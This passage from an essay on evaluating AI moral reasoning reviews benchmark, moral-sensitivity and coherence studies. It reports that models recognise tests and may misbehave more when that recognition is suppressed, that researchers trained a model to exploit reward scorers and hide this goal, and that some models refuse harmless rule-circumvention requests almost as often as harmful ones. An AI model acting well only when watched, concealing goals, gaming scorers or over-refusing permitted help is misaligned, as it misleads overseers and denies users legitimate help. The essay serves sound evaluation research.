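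A bigger concern is that the revised scores barely separate strong models from weak ones. Gemma 3 4B, which can run on a laptop, scored 89.0 and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9. Zhu and Lazar also asked models to write their own criteria for 100 dilemmas. The criteria from Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, covered 85.7% of what the philosophers had listed, and those from Claude Opus 4.6 covered 89.0%. The revised benchmark seems to measure knowledge of what a moral analysis should mention, which even small models have. Zhu and Lazar accept that their results don't show whether models reach their judgements for the right reasons.

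### When nobody points out what matters

Whoever writes a short moral dilemma has already done much of the moral reasoning by deciding which facts matter and leaving out most of the others. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar argue in *Beyond Verdicts* that existing evaluations focus too much on whether models match human judgements of such dilemmas.

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens without this help. Six models analysed 12 scenarios from published research, and 22 members of the public each analysed three of them. Both groups listed the morally relevant features, weighted them, gave reasons, reached a conclusion and said what else they would want to know. Then 590 other people compared pairs of answers without knowing which came from a machine. A second experiment, with 586 judges, used 12 new scenarios in which the researchers had removed morally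 loaded language and surrounded the important facts with irrelevant detail.

The table gives their results as the probability that a judge would prefer a model's list of relevant features to a list by a member of the public. "No clear difference" means the gap could easily be due to chance.

| Model | Published scenarios | New scenarios with irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | no clear difference |
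| o1 | 56% | no clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no clear difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | no clear difference | no clear difference |

Kilov and colleagues call this a striking reversal, although most of the gaps are small. The human answers also had an advantage, because the researchers chose the best of several for each scenario but used each model's first attempt. The new scenarios were both noisier than the old ones and absent from the models' training text, so either change could explain the drop. On the remaining tasks, such as giving reasons and drawing a conclusion, no model did significantly worse than the public, except Claude and Gemini at weighting the features.

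The second experiment also included professional philosophers, and the judges did not prefer their answers to the public's. Perhaps training in ethics doesn't help people notice what matters in everyday situations, or perhaps lay judges can't recognise the benefit.

Newer models seem to cope better with noise. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 1,000 scenarios. Each model listed the relevant features of the original scenario and of versions with irrelevant details, emotional anecdotes or an unrelated conversation added. A program then scored how similar in meaning each altered version's list was to the original's. The models averaged between 0.80 and 0.86, while lists for unrelated scenarios averaged about 0.61. A much weaker model scored close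 to 0.61 in several conditions, so the measure can detect failure.

Scoring above the floor is a weak test, because the score averages over all the features on a list. Suppose a model lists ten features and the noise makes it miss the most important one. If the other nine still match at 0.86 and the missing one scores 0.61, the average is 0.835, only slightly below 0.86. The paper also acknowledges that a model giving the same vague list every time would look perfectly stable.

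A model may list the same features of a case each time and still change its verdict. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) added short, irrelevant emotional stories to moral dilemmas. Zhu and Lazar report that the stories could shift models' judgements by more than 30%, even when the right answer was fairly clear. The later study by Kilov and colleagues used the same stories and found that the features models listed stayed much the same. The two studies tested different models, which may explain the difference. A sad story may also change a model's conclusion even when the model identifies the right facts.

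### When models recognise a test

All of these results come from tests, and a model may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) showed models a mix of transcripts from tests and real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for human raters.

Developers report the same problem in system cards, the documents they publish about a model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) says that the model raised the possibility that it was being tested in about 13% of transcripts from one set of automated tests. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising tests, misbehaviour became more common in some cases. According to the card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), the outside testing group Apollo Research found no flagrant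 misbehaviour in early versions, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo gave no formal assessment.

Good behaviour in a test that the model recognises is weak evidence of good values, just as a cashier's honesty in front of a working camera is weak evidence that they would be honest without it. Recognising a test isn't a sign of bad goals, since a model with good goals could recognise it too. Some test scenarios are also contrived, and a model might reasonably treat them as fiction.

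The problem of models recognising tests is worst for the tests we could learn most from. We learned more about people's motives from cases where the local rule was harmful, such as when it forbade sheltering refugees. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, Lazar says his group wants to test whether models would help people get around clearly unjust orders from illegitimate regimes, but expects difficulty because models may recognise the scenarios as tests.

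### Experiments that only work on machines

Researchers can also ask a model the same question thousands of times with no memory of earlier attempts, which they could never do with a person. Lazar describes a study that used this to check whether models' preferences are coherent. The researchers wrote 100 sets of seven statements, with each set ordered from the least to the most important version of the same thing. They compared every version with 30 other statements, 20 times each, for a total of 420,000 choices per model. A coherent model that chooses saving ten people over some alternative half the time should choose saving a hundred over it at least as often. The best models scored between 70 and 80% on this test of coherence.

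No human volunteer could make 420,000 choices, and the results would show if a model were making up its preferences as it went along. But a ruthless agent could also have coherent preferences. And if the model recognises the whole exercise as a test, more questions of the same kind add very little evidence about its values, just as seeing someone return ten overpayments under the same camera adds little to seeing them return one.

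Comparing models with different training histories is more promising. GLM 4.5 Base, which was trained to predict text but had no later training, scored only 10% on coherence. That suggests later training makes preferences much more orderly, though a better comparison would use the same model before and after. Lazar also reports that models were more coherent on matters close to those covered in their later training. He suspects that on more distant matters their preferences become disordered, like the base model's, but his group has not yet tested this.

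Models from different developers differ most clearly when a rule is bad. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) asked models to help people get around unjust, absurd or illegitimate rules in cases where helping would harm nobody. They also included requests that a model ought to refuse. According to Lazar, OpenAI's GPT models refused nearly as often whether or not the rule deserved respect, while xAI's Grok tended to help with both kinds of request. Claude and Gemini distinguished better between the two kinds of request, though they also defended some bad rules.

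Lazar blames OpenAI's published instructions for its models, which he thinks make the models too deferential to authority. If he is right, much of what looks like principle when a model refuses is compliance with norms its developer trained into it. The comparison can't prove his explanation, because the companies' models differ in many other ways and much of their training is secret. A model that can distinguish good rules from bad ones also may not care about the people the rules affect, since it may have learned only which rules its raters considered unjust.

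Researchers can also look inside a model while it works. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that any goal fits any behaviour assumes an observer who sees only the behaviour. Internal evidence could in principle distinguish between explanations that predict the same conduct, such as that a cashier is honest but needs a reminder, or that he is selfish and fears the camera.

In the best demonstration so far, Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in the systems that score its answers and to hide this goal. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model. Three teams could examine its internal workings and training data, and all three discovered the goal. The fourth could only talk to the model and failed.

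The successful teams could search training documents related to the goal, so their success doesn't show that internal inspection is enough. They also knew there was something to find. A goal that arose by accident might have no document describing it and no clear boundary inside the model. Finding that a model represents harm to others also doesn't show how the model uses that information, since a con artist also needs to know what hurts people.

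### Is reliable behaviour enough?

Perhaps we don't need to know why a model behaves well. A frightened patient who gets sound advice benefits whether the model cared about them or only imitated someone who would. Doctors prescribed aspirin because it worked, decades before anyone understood how. On this view, developers should test models as widely as they can without trying to establish their motives.

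Haas and colleagues reply that competence matters because we want reliability, and they expect competence to be the best evidence that a model will perform well at scale. But unlike aspirin, which works the same way whether or not it is in a trial, a model may behave differently when it is being tested.

Suppose a model gives no bad answers in 10,000 varied tests. We can be about 95% confident that it fails less than 0.03% of the time in conditions like those of the tests. But suppose that 1% of real use involves circumstances that the tests left out, and that the model fails in half of those cases. Its overall failure rate would be at least 0.5%, about 17 times the limit that the tests seemed to establish. Another 10,000 tests of the same kind would not reveal this, but we might discover it if we knew that the model's good answers depended on some feature of the tests.

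Lazar makes a similar argument about AI agents. They will meet far more situations than anyone can list in advance, so developers have to rely on whatever produces the good behaviour to keep producing it in new situations. He is fairly optimistic that developers can build models with the necessary judgement, but he says most of his group's work so far concerns whether models recognise moral reasons, not whether they act on them.

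The alternative is to use a model only in conditions that resemble its tests. Lazar accepts that this is possible but thinks it would waste much of what agents could do and will become harder as they grow more capable. How much is lost depends on the job. A hospital could quite safely use a well-tested model to answer questions about visiting hours without knowing anything about its goals. Allocating organs for transplant is riskier because new treatments and unusual patients keep arriving, and a model that had learned to make decisions that reviewers approve of could go wrong in just those cases where the reviewers didn't know what to look for.
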